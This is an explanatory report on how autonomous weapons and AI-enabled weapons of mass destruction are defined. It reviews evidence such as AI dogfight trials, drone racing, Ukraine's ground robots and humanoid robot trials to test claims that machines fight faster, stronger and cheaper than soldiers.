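# Autonomous soldiers and AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

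## What the terms mean and how the two arguments run

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have carried simple ones for decades, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Many more kinds of weapon could now work the same way. Cheap drones do much of the killing in the war in Ukraine, and software can recognise a vehicle in a camera image. On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command devoted to autonomous and robotic weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

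Many writers argue that machines able to fight without human direction will be faster, stronger and cheaper than soldiers, and that armies will therefore adopt them whatever the danger. A separate argument is that autonomy is most dangerous when combined with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), usually defined as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. People who dispute these arguments often mean different things by "autonomous", and sometimes by "mass destruction" too.

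### Autonomous weapons

The usual starting point for defining autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from an operator. The definition depends on what people still have to do after switching the weapon on, not on its technical sophistication, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

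The directive contrasts these with semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. An officer who fires a missile at one column has therefore selected the target, even if the missile picks the vehicle within the column. If the officer instead sends the missile to look for any tank of a given model, the missile selects the target. The directive also defines a type of autonomous weapon called operator-supervised, which a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. These weapons still count as autonomous because they can fire without a person's approval.

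Many writers prefer to say that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These phrases are convenient, but their meanings vary. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "on-the-loop" for a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a person has selected. In American defence usage, the same rifle would be "in the loop", and "on the loop" would mean a weapon that chooses its own targets while a person watches.

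According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it bans some. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Every weapon under the directive, autonomous or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and US officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning across weapons and situations. This standard is looser than human control, which is a person's power to understand, approve, limit or stop a particular use of force. A commander may exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon but have no control over what it then hits.

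Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" before "operator", but the meaning is unchanged because the directive also defines an operator as a person. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. This report uses the 2023 definitions, which a revision may replace. The order set off a public quarrel over the wording. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) started from the premise that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

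The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon in its 2021 position as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then launches a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape of a vehicle or the signal of a radar. The Turkish outlet Anews described these weapons in similar terms in November 2026 and added that the person who operates one may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

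The two definitions agree about most weapons but differ on intermediate cases, such as a homing missile that locks on to its target only after launch. Under the directive, the missile is semi-autonomous as long as its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Under the Red Cross definition, there is a fair case for calling the same missile autonomous, since a match between sensor data and a target profile triggers the strike. The directive also leaves out some classes of device entirely, including mines and cyber capabilities. These differences arise because the Pentagon wanted a rule for deciding which programmes need a signature, while the Red Cross wanted to mark the point at which a weapon's user no longer knows whom it will hurt.

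Both definitions depend on the word "select", whose meaning is unclear. In a comment on an earlier version of the directive, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the autonomous weapons researcher Heather Roff asked whether it means "detect" or "select". The 2023 text defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. That helps only a little, because the same few lines of code may both identify a tank and choose it for attack.

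### Remote control, and AI that gives advice

A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed, but a human at a distance chooses its targets, so the lack of a crew on board is not evidence of autonomy. Most of the drones in the news are of this kind. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a typical strike in Ukraine requires a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the decision. One small drone therefore needs three to six people, all of whom depend on a radio link. If jamming or a hill cuts the link, most such drones crash or drift away. Removing the need for the link is one of the main reasons for giving a drone autonomy.

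AI can also be used outside the weapon, to advise the commander. Such software merges reports from satellites and drones, marks likely targets on a map and ranks them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets." The directive supports this distinction, because it counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous even if it cues targets to an operator and prioritizes selected targets, provided the operator decides what to attack.

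Bondar and Mande think the line is in the wrong place, or soon will be. They argue that officials look for autonomy in the drone, while the choice of target is moving into software that commands many drones at once. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether in a munition or in the commanding software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under this definition, software that gives an officer a ranked list to pick from is only advising. If the top entry goes straight to a drone as an order, the software and drone together form an autonomous weapon, although neither would be one alone. An officer who approves each entry in a few seconds, without the means to check it, falls between these cases. That system is semi-autonomous by the letter of the definition, but the definition does not establish how much human control it leaves.

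### Five cases

A soldier buries a landmine and leaves, and months later it explodes under whoever steps on it, a victim nobody chose. The directive avoids the question of whether the mine is autonomous by excluding mines by name. Under the Red Cross wording, the mine counts as a very crude autonomous weapon, because its pressure plate is a sensor and "anything above a certain weight" is its target profile. People who find this absurd usually want to call the mine automated, meaning that it carries out one pre-set reaction, and to keep "autonomous" for machines that search or choose. Roff raises this distinction as a further problem with the definitions, and it is hard to say how much searching would make a machine autonomous.

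*A ship's anti-missile gun.* The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun. In its automatic mode, the radar finds an incoming object, a computer checks its speed and course, and the gun fires. Sailors can switch it off, but *Warfare* still places it outside the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". Under the directive, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is exempt from the senior review because it is supervised and defends a crewed ship by shooting at objects in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Hardly anyone wants to ban the gun, yet it meets the definition. Most people accept it because it fires at missiles, over open water, for short periods, but the definition mentions none of these conditions.

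A *loitering munition* is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before it dives. Israel's Harpy, built to destroy radars, can circle for up to two and a half hours, and the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts (2021) placed it between the upper tiers of autonomy. Whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on its orders. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, written before the 2023 update, put loitering munitions outside the American definition when they wait for the right moment to hit a target that a person has already designated. A Harpy sent to hit whichever radar switches on is autonomous, since "any radar" is a class of target rather than a specific group.

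With a drone that has terminal guidance, the pilot steers to within sight of a truck and marks it on the screen, and software flies the last stretch, often because jamming is worst close to the target. The directive classifies this as semi-autonomous because a person picked the truck. The same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if the truck disappears behind a barn and the software locks on to another one, or if the unit sends the drone to a road with instructions to hit any truck on it. The airframe, camera and chip are the same in every case, so an inspector could not tell by looking whether the drone was semi-autonomous or autonomous.

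*An armed humanoid robot* is classified by how much a person controls, not by its shape. If a soldier in a bunker controls its arms and trigger, it is a remotely operated weapon. If it walks by itself but fires only at people an operator has marked, it is semi-autonomous. If it patrols a street and shoots people it identifies as enemies, it is an autonomous weapon, as a sentry gun that selected targets the same way would be.

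The humanoid does illustrate a difference between an autonomous weapon and an autonomous soldier. An autonomous soldier is a machine of any shape that does a combatant's work on its own, including finding its way across terrain, searching buildings, holding a position and accepting a surrender. The anti-missile gun selects and attacks targets but does none of this. Confusing the two ideas explains some contradictory claims about what exists today. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which they mean a drone that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the manner of attack. They later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is consistent with the first claim only if "autonomous" has a different meaning there.

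### Swarms and mere numbers

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust their behaviour to one another to reach a common goal. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre by Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on uncrewed systems, gives the standard account. It distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", which are many drones that do not communicate with each other and that people coordinate, either live or through a program written in advance. The distinction does not depend on the number of drones or the distance between them. Five drones miles apart form a swarm if they pass each other information and act on it, while a thousand drones with a thousand pilots do not. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by Bondar and Mande's figures, but that number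 alone does not make them a swarm.

The distinction between a swarm and drones en masse has practical effects. Because human attention is limited, people can coordinate far fewer drones when the drones do nothing to coordinate themselves. A defender can try to jam the messages between a swarm's drones or exploit flaws in its program, while the weak point of drones en masse is the link to their operators. A swarm is also harder to build, because making a hundred drones cooperate is a serious technical problem, especially for groups without state support, whereas anyone can buy that many.

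Swarms and drones en masse are easy to confuse, even in Kallenborn's own examples. He cites the thousand drones that drew the Olympic rings at the 2018 Games to illustrate swarm behaviour, but if they flew pre-programmed choreography, they were drones en masse by his definition.

A drone swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. In January 2017 the US Defense Department announced a test of 103 microdrones that made decisions collectively but carried no arms. An armed swarm could coordinate its own flight while a person chose every target. Kallenborn worries most about what he calls an "armed, fully autonomous drone swarm", in which the drones both move and choose targets by themselves.

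### Weapons of mass destruction

The United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction has the strongest claim to international authority. It covers atomic explosive weapons, weapons that use radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect" to these. Kallenborn dates the wording to 1946 and credits the General Assembly, while other accounts date it to August 1948 and credit the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments. The two dates probably belong to two texts. The Assembly's first resolution, of January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other weapons suited to mass destruction but did not contain this list, so 1948 is the better date for the definition.

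Governments have not kept to it. Seth Carus, who made a study of the term, found 20 different definitions in use within the US government alone. They fall into six groups, which Kallenborn reports as follows:

1. nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
2. the same with radiological weapons added (the four together go by the abbreviation CBRN);
3. CBRN weapons and high explosives;
4. CBRN weapons, but only where they cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people;
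5. any weapon that causes massive destruction or kills large numbers, CBRN or not;
6. weapons of mass destruction or mass "effect", which may take in cyberattacks that cause massive disruption.

Some of these definitions go by the type of weapon, some by what it does, and the fourth group by both. A list of types is easy to apply but gives no principle for deciding whether something new belongs on it. A definition by effect is too broad, since it includes things like the airliners of September 11, 2001, or a chemical plant that terrorists might blow up. Carus regards the UN definition as authoritative, but Kallenborn objects that chemical and biological weapons vary too much in their effects for "comparable" to set a threshold. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, and a definition that used that as its standard would include handguns.

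Some writers would drop the term "weapons of mass destruction" because it lumps together weapons that work by different physical principles and differ enormously in the harm they do. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) replies that the substitute terms do the same, and that two treaties, on outer space and on the seabed, restrict "weapons of mass destruction" without defining them, so someone will have to decide what the term covers. The CBRN list is enough for most purposes. The wider, effect-based definition matters only when asking whether a weapon made of ordinary explosives could ever count as a WMD.

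### Three ways AI and these weapons can meet

"AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction" can refer to three quite different things.

Autonomous weapons might become so numerous that they amount to a WMD themselves. This idea rests on scalability, which means that the harm a force can do grows with its number of weapons and is not limited by its number of people. Kallenborn quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped make the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about tiny killer drones, as saying "you can launch as many as you want." Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify as WMD even if they carry no nuclear, chemical or biological material.

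Autonomous systems might instead control the release or delivery of weapons that already exist. Software could take over part of nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures used to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An uncrewed vehicle could carry a warhead, or a drone could spray a chemical agent. Each of these would remove people from some step between a warning and the weapon's use.

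AI might also help people make such weapons. The added ability a person gains from using AI this way is called uplift. A program that explains how to culture a pathogen may run on an ordinary laptop. It is not a weapon and selects no targets, so none of the definitions of autonomy above applies to it.

The remedies have little in common. Limits on the size or design of swarms would not keep a missile-warning program from misreading its data, and a rule that only a president may order a nuclear launch would not stop a terrorist from getting help from a chatbot.

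### The arguments as premises

The first argument concerns autonomous soldiers and runs in five steps.

1. Machines can fight faster than people.
2. Machines are stronger than people: they can carry more, endure more and go where soldiers cannot.
3. Machines cost less than the soldiers and crewed weapons they would replace.
4. Armies will therefore adopt them, and will loosen human control in order to get the full benefit.
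5. War will therefore become likelier, less controllable, or easier to turn on civilians.

Critics are not the only people who put forward versions of this argument. A revised American targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed in 2026 moves from speed to autonomy in almost the same words, stating that the pace of future war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bondar and Mande argue from cost. They write that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the effort to bring home its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. They conclude that it makes economic and moral sense to send machines forward and pull people back. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said in 2005 that robots are not afraid and "don't forget their orders".

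Premises 1 to 3 are comparisons, and each needs a defined measure. Speed could mean how fast the weapon flies or how much time passes between seeing a target and firing at it. Cost is best measured as cost per effect, the average cost of achieving one result, such as hitting one target, with failed attempts included. If a drone costs a twentieth as much as a shell but hits a hundredth as often, it costs five times as much per hit.

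Premise 4 claims both adoption and loosened human control, but the first can happen without the second. An army might buy a million drones and keep a human pilot for every one of them. The argument therefore needs a reason why adoption would loosen control, usually that the human is the slow or expensive part and that a rival who removes the human will win. Premise 5 offers three outcomes, and the argument needs only one of them to be true. War might become more likely because leaders risk fewer of their own people. It might become less controllable through a flash war, in which automated systems interact to start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene. Leaders might also find it easier to use force against civilians, because a machine cannot refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

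The second argument is shorter and concerns the meeting with WMD.

1. Autonomous systems make errors, and people can misuse them.
2. Where weapons of mass destruction are involved, a single error or act of misuse can kill very many people.
3. The combination therefore calls for special limits, stricter than those on other autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon itself accepts the first premise in some form, since the directive lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen situations among the possible causes of failure. Kallenborn adds a cause specific to swarms, in which one drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports and passes the mistake on to all the others.

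The second premise relies on expected deaths, which are the chance of an error multiplied by the deaths it would cause. For example, a hypothetical drone that errs once in a thousand uses and kills two people each time has an expected toll of 0.002 deaths per use. A weapon that errs only once in a million uses but kills 100,000 people each time has an expected toll of 0.1, fifty times as much, although it is a thousand times more reliable. On this reasoning, a standard of reliability that suits ordinary weapons can be far too lax for weapons of mass destruction.

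The argument also depends on a comparison with people, who misread radar screens and abuse their authority too. Its defenders must hold either that autonomy adds to the danger people already pose, or that at such stakes a person should be able to stop the process even if the machine errs less often. Of the three combinations of AI and WMD, the argument applies most directly to automated release, where one false alarm could lead to one catastrophic launch. A swarm would kill through thousands of small attacks, so a single error matters only if it spreads. An AI system can help someone make a nerve agent without making any error, so in that case the argument rests entirely on misuse.

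## Are autonomous machines faster and stronger than soldiers?

The argument about autonomous soldiers starts from the claims that machines fight faster than people and are stronger. Missiles are faster than any soldier and trucks can carry more, but armies have used both for generations without replacing their infantry. The argument holds only if machines are faster or stronger at the work soldiers do, in the conditions in which soldiers do it.

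A machine may react faster than a soldier. To test this, an experimenter must give both the same information and time their responses. A machine may also move faster, but that depends on the ground, and its speed on a running track is poor evidence of its speed across a shelled field. A group of machines may coordinate faster than a group of people, because machines can divide up targets and change plans without talking over a radio. Good evidence for this would be how many machines one person can direct and how quickly the group reorganises after losing some of its members.

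Strength covers several qualities. A useful measure of physical force is the load a machine can move over rough ground. Endurance can be measured in hours of useful work, after subtracting the time for charging and repairs. For acceleration, radiation and chemicals, the level at which the machine fails can be compared with the level that disables a person. A machine feels neither fear nor fatigue, so tests should check whether its performance holds up under fire and late in a long mission. If someone steers it from a distance, the test has to include that person, who can tire.

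Any test also has to record whether a person was steering the machine.

### Dogfights and drone races

The best-known test of reaction time was a simulated dogfight. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter and shoot at another with its gun. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, won. It then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, in all five rounds.

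The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and speed at every moment, information no real fighter has, while the pilot had to look around for his opponent. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide, but a collision in a simulator hurts no one. The 5–0 score is good evidence of fast, accurate aiming with perfect information, but much weaker evidence about real air combat, where much of the skill is in finding the enemy first, usually from far beyond gun range.

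DARPA and the Air Force then moved the experiment into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but, according to officials, never had to take over during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme's 21 flights. The flights showed that software can manoeuvre safely at close quarters in a real jet, but officials did not disclose who won, so the results do not show that it does so better than a pilot.

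In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a program called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic. It practised combat beyond visual range, which is closer to how modern jets fight than close-range combat is, and on the third flight its opponent was another real Gripen. Centaur told the safety pilot aboard when to fire, and the missiles were simulated. In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 fired a live missile and shot down a jet-powered target drone over Australia. It was working with crewed aircraft, and the target did not fight back. The prototype uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force has flown since August 2025 also take their orders from people.

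Drone racing allows a fairer comparison, because people and programs can fly the same machine through the same gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes races between a program called Swift and three human champions. Swift, which relied on the drone's own camera and motion sensor, won 15 of 25 races and had the fastest race time. It took about 40 thousandths of a second to act on what it sensed, compared with about 220 for the human pilots.

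In later races, autonomous drones have both beaten human champions and lost to them. In April 2025, in Abu Dhabi, a drone programmed by a team from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of a professional racing league in a knockout contest. It used a single camera and reached about 96 km/h. At the next edition of the event, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone in a match that went to the ninth and last race.

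All these races took place on a fixed course that the teams could practise on, and nobody jammed the drones or shot at them. Even so, most of Swift's ten defeats came from hitting a gate or the other drone. The human pilots could sometimes carry on after a crash, but Swift's makers had not trained it to recover from one. The races are convincing evidence about reaction time, which they measured most directly, but a soldier's harder problem is often deciding what to react to.

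Coordination has had fewer public tests. In November 2021, at the last field exercise of a DARPA programme on swarms for urban combat, one person controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, which built the system. Practice at the front is far less advanced. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each additional drone generally still requires another operator. At that ratio, a thousand drones can coordinate only as fast as their operators can communicate with each other.

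### Acceleration, radiation and chemicals

An old claim for uncrewed aircraft is that they can turn harder than a pilot could stand. None of the flights tested this, because the simulated F-16 had the limits of a real one, and the X-62A and the Gripen carried people. A fit pilot in a pressure suit tolerates about nine times the force of gravity for a short time. Air-to-air missiles have exceeded that limit for decades, and they turn at thirty times the force of gravity or more. An uncrewed fighter could also exceed it, but only if its builders made the airframe strong enough, which adds weight.

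Machines also withstand far more radiation than people, though it eventually damages them too. In February 2017, engineers at the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant sent a cleaning robot into the containment vessel of reactor 2, where they estimated the radiation at up to 650 sieverts an hour. A person would receive a fatal dose there in under a minute. The robot lasted about two hours before its camera image deteriorated and the engineers pulled it out.

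Nerve agents kill by disabling an enzyme that nerves and muscles need. Machines don't have this enzyme, so nerve agents can't disable them this way, but people still have to decontaminate a machine before they can repair it. In ordinary fighting, water and dust are a greater threat to a robot than poison.

### Ukraine's ground robots

The largest body of combat evidence comes from Ukraine's ground robots, which are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 7,000 missions in January* that they carried out more than 7,000 "combat and logistics missions" in January 2026. The ministry's later *Robots at work* (2026) gave the exact figure as 7,511 but described all of them as logistics and evacuation missions. By August the monthly count was 25,143. The total had reached nearly 168,000 by mid-October, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?*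 (2026).

Part of this growth may reflect better reporting. Units log missions in DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and earn points for verified results. The ministry's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems* reports that 82 units joined the scheme within two weeks in December 2025. The number of units using robots rose from 67 in November to 167 in March, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. Missions per unit therefore rose only from about 43 to about 54 a month, so most of the early increase came from more units using robots.

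Claims about enemy losses are less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that Ukraine gave that figure for the year in November 2026, while its General Staff's separate count since 2022 was 3,213. The two figures may use different definitions of a hit, but readers cannot tell from the totals.

Very few of the missions involve fighting. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and only 2 percent are combat. The brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. The robots cover the last leg of the supply chain, where soldiers used to carry ammunition, water and batteries on their backs. It is therefore fair to compare the robots' physical strength with a soldier's for this work,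 and the robots are stronger.

On the ground, autonomous machines are no faster than soldiers. Ground robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, and real missions can be far slower. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to travel about 12 km each way to fetch a wounded soldier. It averaged about 2 km/h, less than half of walking pace. Commanders sent it because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. A drone hit the robot on the way and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

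A second rescue in Bidochko's account better shows how such machines are "stronger". A soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a journey of 64 km. Each robot was fragile, but Ukraine could keep sending more, whereas few commanders would send a seventh stretcher team after losing six. One brigade told a manufacturer in late 2025 that it was losing two to five ground robots a day. An army can sustain such losses only if it can easily replace the robots, which depends on their price.

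Commanders also value the robots' endurance. An officer with the call sign Grek, who leads a robot company in Ukraine's Kraken regiment, says in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) that robots do not tire as people do, so they suit transport and long periods of monitoring. An officer in the Khartiia Corps adds that they can go on more missions than a small infantry unit, at any time of day. But a mission may need hours of uninterrupted steering, often at night to hide the robot from drones, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the robots as labour-intensive to deploy. Using them shifts some of the fatigue from soldiers on the route to operators in shelters, who are safer.

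Rough terrain limits the robots more than distance does. Most run on wheels or tracks, which are simple, cheap and easy to repair. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop such vehicles. According to Bidochko, machines that do well on test ranges often first encounter their hardest terrain in combat, and a vehicle suited to a town may fail in dense woodland. Tonya Levchuk, who runs the Liberty Ukraine Foundation, told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to be wider and smoother for robots to get through.

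Jamming is the other main obstacle, since most of the robots, like most aerial drones, depend on a link to an operator. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming but limits the robot's range, and an explosion can cut it. Many Ukrainian units use the Starlink satellite network instead. Since mid-2026 Russia has operated jammers that flood the frequencies of Starlink terminals. Even without interference, Bidochko notes, Starlink often cannot carry a continuous video stream from an armed robot. If the video fails, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

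More autonomy would ease this problem, but little of it is used on the ground. RAND's commentary describes Ukraine's ground robots as mostly remotely operated, with autonomous functions for particular jobs such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. Bidochko writes that most "autonomous" systems follow a preset route or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics, which makes such machines, estimates that at most 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Ukraine's mission count is therefore very strong evidence that remotely operated robots are useful, but it provides almost no evidence about autonomous ones.

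### Positions taken without infantry

The same question about control applies to the most striking Ukrainian claims. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian losses, and that its defenders had surrendered. Newsmax reported in *Zelenskyy* (2026) that officials did not say where the position was and that nobody could independently verify the claim. In early May, Ukrainian National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared another fortified position using only drones and ground robots, according to News Anyway. In July an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun to Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, where the robot drove ashore and engaged targets. The gun had AI-assisted targeting but was remotely operated.

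A much larger attempt seems to have failed. Russian sources say that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian positions near Lyman in late October 2026. They say that 18 carried pairs of grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were rolling bombs, and that Russian troops spotted the robots and stopped the attack with drones. Ukraine had not confirmed any of this by November 6, according to Defence24. In *Роботи замість піхоти*, the war correspondent David Axe also judged that the attack had apparently failed, and noted that the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack. The robots attacked in daytime, when a column of slow vehicles is easy to see from the air.

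Robots from the same army corps did better in smaller actions earlier in the year, during an operation called Vivaldi. The corps says operators fired grenade launchers from robots at Russian positions, then blew the robots up inside the fortifications. In another action, heavy drones set ground robots down behind Russian lines. The difference suggests that the smaller actions succeeded largely because of surprise, since the robots had less open ground to cross. But Ukrainian sources reported the successes and Russian sources reported the failure, so the comparison is tentative.

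In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, launched a private venture called the Army of Robots. One of its goals is to take a Russian position within twelve months, using robots and drones that work together under shared algorithms, with no infantry in the assault. Another is for a humanoid robot to strike a Russian soldier within six months. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) lists both goals. The first would not be new if machines had already coordinated themselves in the captures of April and May, so people probably steered and coordinated most of the machines in those captures.

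### Humanoid robots

The case for humanoid robots is that they could in principle use the same stairs, vehicles and rifles that were built for people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told CNBC that humanoids could have an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in stairwells, on ladders and in basements, according to the Zambian Observer article *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*.

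In the only known trial in a war zone, Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026. Reports based on *Time* magazine describe their task as reconnaissance, while those based on CNBC describe it as moving supplies. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the trial had proved the robot's potential for picking up supplies. But the MK-1 could carry only about 44 pounds (20 kg), less than an infantryman's usual load. It was not waterproof, and its battery life was too short for large-scale use, according to Thubron in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*.

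The trial also pointed to a need for robots that can get up by themselves after a fall, and for stronger joints and longer battery life, RBC-Ukraine reported in *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2*. A wheeled robot that stops can often stay where it is until help arrives, but a humanoid that falls in mud and can't get up is useless until someone retrieves it. A humanoid is moved by about twenty motors, and each has to work properly, Digi24 noted in *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*.

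Foundation unveiled a second model, the MKII, on November 18, 2026. Foundation says it weighs about 88 kg and can carry 90 kg, run for four to six hours on a charge, and work in rain and dust (Lee, 2026, *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'*). That would be long enough for one delivery, but the evacuation near Pokrovsk took twelve hours. The company does not plan to begin early production until 2027, and RBC-Ukraine reported that it ran short of cash in October and paid its staff late.

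Foundation's leaders talk about robot soldiers but also describe more modest work. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder and former Marine, wants a robot that can use any weapon a person can. But in *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, he told CBN, an American Christian broadcaster, that most of the excitement so far had been about aircraft maintenance, and that hands would need some of the biggest hardware innovations in the field. Foundation says a person will keep the decision to use force, though Pathak told CNBC that some situations with very little time will require fully autonomous decisions.

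China accounted for about 95 percent of global humanoid shipments in 2025, according to Bank of America figures cited in Reuters' *From dance floor to war* (September 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents, which show a growing effort to test humanoids against military requirements and collect the data needed to train them. In June 2026, for example, the People's Liberation Army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to gather and label such data, including data on terrain. Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. This doesn't rule out a secret programme, but it is some evidence that humanoid soldiers are not yet in service.

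The most detailed plan in the review is an August 2025 study by researchers at a test centre of China's National University of Defense Technology. They modelled an assault on an enemy-held building by soldiers and six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or small vehicles. Two teams would split the robots and clear the building room by room, using equipment that the researchers expected to be available in five to ten years. The researchers did not specify the robots' weapons, when the robots could fire, or how they would deal with civilians. The study is therefore evidence of what Chinese planners want, and its robots still fight beside human troops.

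China's state arms company Norinco has a humanoid, Fuxi, that a person can control remotely. Many roboticists told Reuters that the biggest challenge with humanoids is getting them to make all their decisions autonomously. Remote control avoids that problem but, unlike full autonomy, requires a link that the enemy can jam.

The speed of the newest humanoid robots is easy to overrate. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, some robots ran the 100 metres faster than the sprinter Usain Bolt, while others stumbled. Aaron Johnson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that robots face many unpredictable challenges on battlefields. A running track has few of those challenges, so a robot's sprint time is weak evidence of how fast it would cross rubble with a rifle.

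### Fooled sensors and surrendering soldiers

A fast machine can also make mistakes quickly. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes an exercise with US Marines. DARPA engineers spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people as the Marines walked around it. Then eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree.

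A human sentry would have noticed a walking box. The software had learned what people look like when they walk, and the Marines needed only a few minutes to think of something it had not learned. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and those tricks might fail today. But an enemy will keep inventing new ones, while engineers can train the software only on examples they already have. Foundation also hopes to use deception, and has suggested that a robot with a heat signature like a person's could confuse the enemy.

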